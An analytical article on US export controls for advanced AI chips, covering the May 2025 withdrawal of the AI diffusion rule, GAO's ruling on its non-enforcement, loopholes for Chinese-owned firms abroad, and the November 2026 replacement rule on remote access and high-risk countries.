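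Huawei could not have supplied many of them in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS under Trump, told Congress that June that the company could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese customers. Even if each chip had matched an H100, 200,000 would have filled the three-year caps of only four countries. Kessler also warned that China was "catching up quickly", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

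Chinese AI chips were still in short supply in 2026. Feith cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States that year. Feith was arguing for stricter controls, but Huawei's behaviour also suggests a shortage. It raised the price of one of its main chips, the Ascend 950DT, by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The Chinese AI company DeepSeek planned to use at least 160,000 of those chips in a single data centre, yet leading Chinese developers still trained their models largely on Nvidia's.

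Glueck had conceded in February 2025 that Chinese chips might be "inferior for now". The longer-term argument was that buyers could compensate by using more chips, and that foreign demand would pay for Chinese manufacturers to improve. The first claim is plausible, and Huawei sells large linked systems on that basis. The second is doubtful for the years the caps covered, because Huawei already had more orders than it could fill, and US controls cut it off from the best foreign memory chips and limited its access to chipmaking equipment. More foreign customers would probably have raised prices before they raised output. The evidence so far doesn't rule out that the extra revenue would have helped Chinese manufacturers improve over ten years.

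Huawei has looked for customers abroad anyway. Stan (2026) reported in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* that Huawei offered in August 2026 to build data centres in Egypt with 2,008 Ascend chips, and that the US State Department began assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Huawei's deal would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips for AI data centres, after more than a year of failed attempts in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, according to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026). At the speed Huawei has announced for the 950DT, the chips would total at most about 16 million TPP. A single Egyptian buyer could have imported that much from Nvidia in a year under the diffusion rule's small-order exception.

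Malaysia was considering a larger purchase for a $494 million project to keep national data under domestic control. It had not announced a supplier when *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) described the plan in September. By then the United States had gone 16 months without enforcing the caps, so the caps cannot have been keeping Malaysia from buying American chips, although fear of future limits may have played a part.

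## The May 2025 withdrawal and the November 2026 replacement

When the Trump administration took office, it had less than four months before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule. On 7 May 2025, eight days before the deadline, it announced that it would withdraw the rule. Bajwa and Freifeld reported that the Commerce Department called the rule too complex and bureaucratic. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, quotes the department's promise of "a much simpler rule that unleashes American innovation". The replacement came 18 months later, in November 2026.

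### The announcement of 13 May

The department made its decision official six days later. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Poland and Switzerland had made much the same complaint. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, instructed its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalise the rescission and issue a replacement "in the future". The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that BIS gave no timeline and did not describe what the new rule would contain.

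Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS issued the same day. In one, BIS warned companies about using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models. It based the warning on General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in an item while knowing that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. A chip made abroad with American technology can fall under those rules, so a company that buys or uses one made without a required licence may itself be violating them.

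Another document warned of the consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it emphasised "catch-all" controls, under which a seller's knowledge of how a customer will use an item can trigger a licence requirement. The last document advised companies on how to prevent chips from being diverted from their supply chains. All three depended on what a seller knew or could find out about a customer, and none replaced the diffusion rule's limits on quantity.

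### "Initiated" or "announced"

BIS published two versions of the press release. On the web page, dated 13 May, it wrote that the department had "announced" a rescission, but in the linked PDF, dated 12 May, it wrote "initiated". Akin also used "initiated" in its 13 May summary and added on 16 May that BIS had published an updated press release, so the web wording may be a later revision.

"Initiated" is the more accurate word, though neither word means the rule was gone. Commerce later explained that it had only begun the process of removing the rule.

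Many headlines went further. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported the rescission as complete, the AP wrote that the department "has rescinded" the rule, and even Akin put "Rescinds" in its title. Reuters' headlines of the previous week had correctly used the future tense ("will rescind" and "to rescind").

### Why the rule was still law

The worldwide licence requirement was still in the regulations in April 2026, almost a year after BIS had told its officials to ignore it.

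In March 2026 Alper and Nellis reported that officials were considering a very different replacement, which would tie large foreign purchases of chips to investment in the United States. This would have made access to chips negotiable, and a buyer's willingness to invest is weak evidence of whether its chips will leak to China. BIS's summary of the rule it eventually issued contains no investment condition.

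Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, challenged the non-enforcement policy in November 2025. She asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect, so that Congress can block them.

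Commerce argued that the press release was only a first step and a public statement of how the department meant to use its discretion. GAO agreed about the rescission in its decision of 12 May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, because Commerce had not yet taken any of the steps needed to carry it out. But GAO found that the order not to enforce the rule was final. The order applied to every company, and Commerce had attached no draft or comment period to it. The order therefore counted as a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

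Agencies have some freedom over enforcement. GAO contrasted Commerce's policy with the Education Department's temporary halt to reporting missed student-loan payments to credit bureaus. Borrowers still owed the payments and interest kept accruing, so their legal obligations had not changed. Under Commerce's policy, companies could stop applying for licences and filing reports. Commerce had told GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", and GAO cited that statement as evidence against Commerce.

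The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the diffusion rule. The government generally has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so a later administration could in theory pursue a company for a sale made while BIS was not enforcing the rule. The company could argue that it had relied on the press release. Warren had the GAO decision printed in the Congressional Record, but BIS kept its policy.

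### Chinese-owned companies abroad

The withdrawal also created doubt about a restriction older than the diffusion rule. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself was in a country such as Malaysia. In January 2025 BIS moved this requirement, for the most powerful class of chips, into the same section of the regulations as the new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later it stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement without explaining how this affected the older one.

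BIS had left the licence requirement for a less powerful class of chips in place. An exporter who read the regulations and the press release together could therefore have concluded that a Chinese subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur needed a licence to buy the weaker chips but not the most powerful ones.

BIS rejected that reading on Sunday 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that non-enforcement had never covered sales to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, because the license requirement for those sales predated the diffusion rule. Baker McKenzie also read the withdrawal as a return to the 2023 requirement. Crowell & Moring (2026), another law firm, agreed that the requirement remained in force but thought the withdrawal had created an ambiguity, which the guidance resolved.

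Reuters called it a "potential loophole" that Commerce had created, in a report that The Standard in Hong Kong ran without a byline. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, believed that Chinese companies had used it to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, "very likely at scale". An unnamed source in the chip industry estimated that exporters had shipped hundreds of thousands of advanced chips this way.

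BIS has the better legal argument. A sale to a Chinese subsidiary needed a licence under both the 2023 requirement and the diffusion rule, which was still in the regulations. The gap was in enforcement, since a seller could reasonably have thought BIS would not act. The number of sellers who took advantage of it is much less certain, because the only figure comes from one anonymous source. If that source is right, the quantity was several times a Tier 2 country's cap.

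BIS seems to have expected some of these chips to be installed already. The guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS had not defined the term, so operators could not be sure the assurance applied to them.

### The foundry problem

Warren raised a separate problem in a July letter to Kessler, which the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) summarises. Huawei had used a front company to order what may have been millions of advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. In response, BIS issued its January 2025 rule on foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The rule required a foundry to presume that an advanced chip was of the kind that needed an export licence unless the foundry had made certain checks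 on the customer.

That presumption was useful only if such chips needed a licence for every destination. The diffusion rule imposed that worldwide requirement, and Warren argued that when BIS stopped enforcing it, foundries could again ship to unvetted middlemen in third countries. She demanded documents from BIS by 7 August. Her letter did not establish that any chips had reached Huawei this way, but BIS tightened the foundry rule four months later.

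### What the November 2026 rule removed and kept

BIS released the replacement on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, when it appeared in the Federal Register. (AP reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) that it took effect immediately.) Like the diffusion rule, the replacement is an interim final rule, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

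The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Under an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", although it covers the same kinds of chips.

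The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinds the worldwide licence requirement for chips, on which the diffusion rule's national caps depended. It also deletes several licence exceptions and entry 4E091, which required a special licence to export trained model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau now tries to limit who can use the chips that train a model.

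BIS kept two parts of the diffusion rule: an exception for chip manufacturing, called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced chips.

The licence requirements that covered China and dozens of other countries before 2025 are back in force. Poland and Switzerland were not among those countries, so an ordinary company there can now buy any number of chips without a licence, as long as it does not resell them or rent them out in ways the rule restricts.

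### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The largest addition concerns remote access. BIS had decided in 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully rent a Chinese company the use of chips that no one could sell to that company without a licence. The House of Representatives had passed a bill by the Republican Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access, but the bill had not become law.

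The new rule leaves most of the 2009 position standing and controls the chips instead. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS reviews applications case by case. In H100s, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

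It would be about 250 for chips three times as powerful.

This is a low limit, less than half of what a small buyer could have imported in a year without a licence under the diffusion rule. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to train a model at the old weight control's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But BIS also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, which can take far fewer chips than training them.

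The limit applies to the computing power that Chinese companies use, whatever the size of the data centre. Suppose an operator in Malaysia has 5,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese company. Those 500 chips provide 7.9 million TPP, which is under the threshold. If the customer later rents another 300, the total rises to about 12.6 million and the operator needs a licence, even though it installed the chips years earlier. The operator would still need one if the extra 300 were in a second data centre run as a linked system with the first, because the two count together under the rule.

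Data centres that provided more than the threshold before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable", which is understandable because BIS had said for years that renting out computing power was not an export.

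The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS considers them less of a security threat, but the exemption may be hard to enforce. The same chips can switch from running a recommender system to training a language model, so an operator relying on the exemption would have to monitor how its customer used them.

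### The five countries

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

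The requirement does not apply to chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the exporter meets reporting requirements. Stan describes the reports as monthly.

The Brazilian company that wanted 10,000 H100s no longer has to compete with other buyers for room under a national cap. But it has also lost the presumption of approval that applied until the cap was reached, and BIS will now judge its application case by case. An American cloud company could bring the same number of chips to São Paulo without a licence. The diffusion rule also favoured American operators, but it attached security conditions and country limits.

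BIS also gave foundries and chip packagers fewer ways to overcome the presumption that a chip needs a licence. The change applies to chip designers in places subject to a licence requirement or, according to Morrison Foerster, with parent companies there. A front company elsewhere would still face the older, looser conditions if it hid its Chinese owner from the foundry, as Huawei's middleman did with TSMC.

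### Reuters on the delay, and reactions since

On 16 November, Reuters described the Commerce Department as "scrambling to show it is cracking down" after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was under heavy pressure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before amid scrutiny of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The rule came out as Trump was leaving for China to meet Xi Jinping, and Reuters noted that Trump often threatens or takes action over technology before such meetings.

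Reuters wrote that by waiting until November to rescind and replace the diffusion rule, Commerce had allowed "billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips" to flow to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. The Korea Times' copy gives no source for the figure. The word "restricted" could also mislead, because for much of this period, at least as BIS was applying the rules, a Malaysian company could lawfully buy such chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

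The delay probably did harm. But if BIS had enforced the diffusion rule, Malaysia could still have imported chips up to its national cap, and approved operators could have brought in more.

The same report said that companies in the five countries would have to apply for licences, but it left out the exclusion for American-owned ones. A reader could have concluded that Microsoft needed permission to equip its own data centre in Malaysia.

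In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican who had supported the diffusion rule before its release, welcomed the replacement as "an important step". On 23 November BIS added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, effective that day. Three have Megaspeed in their names, according to *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.
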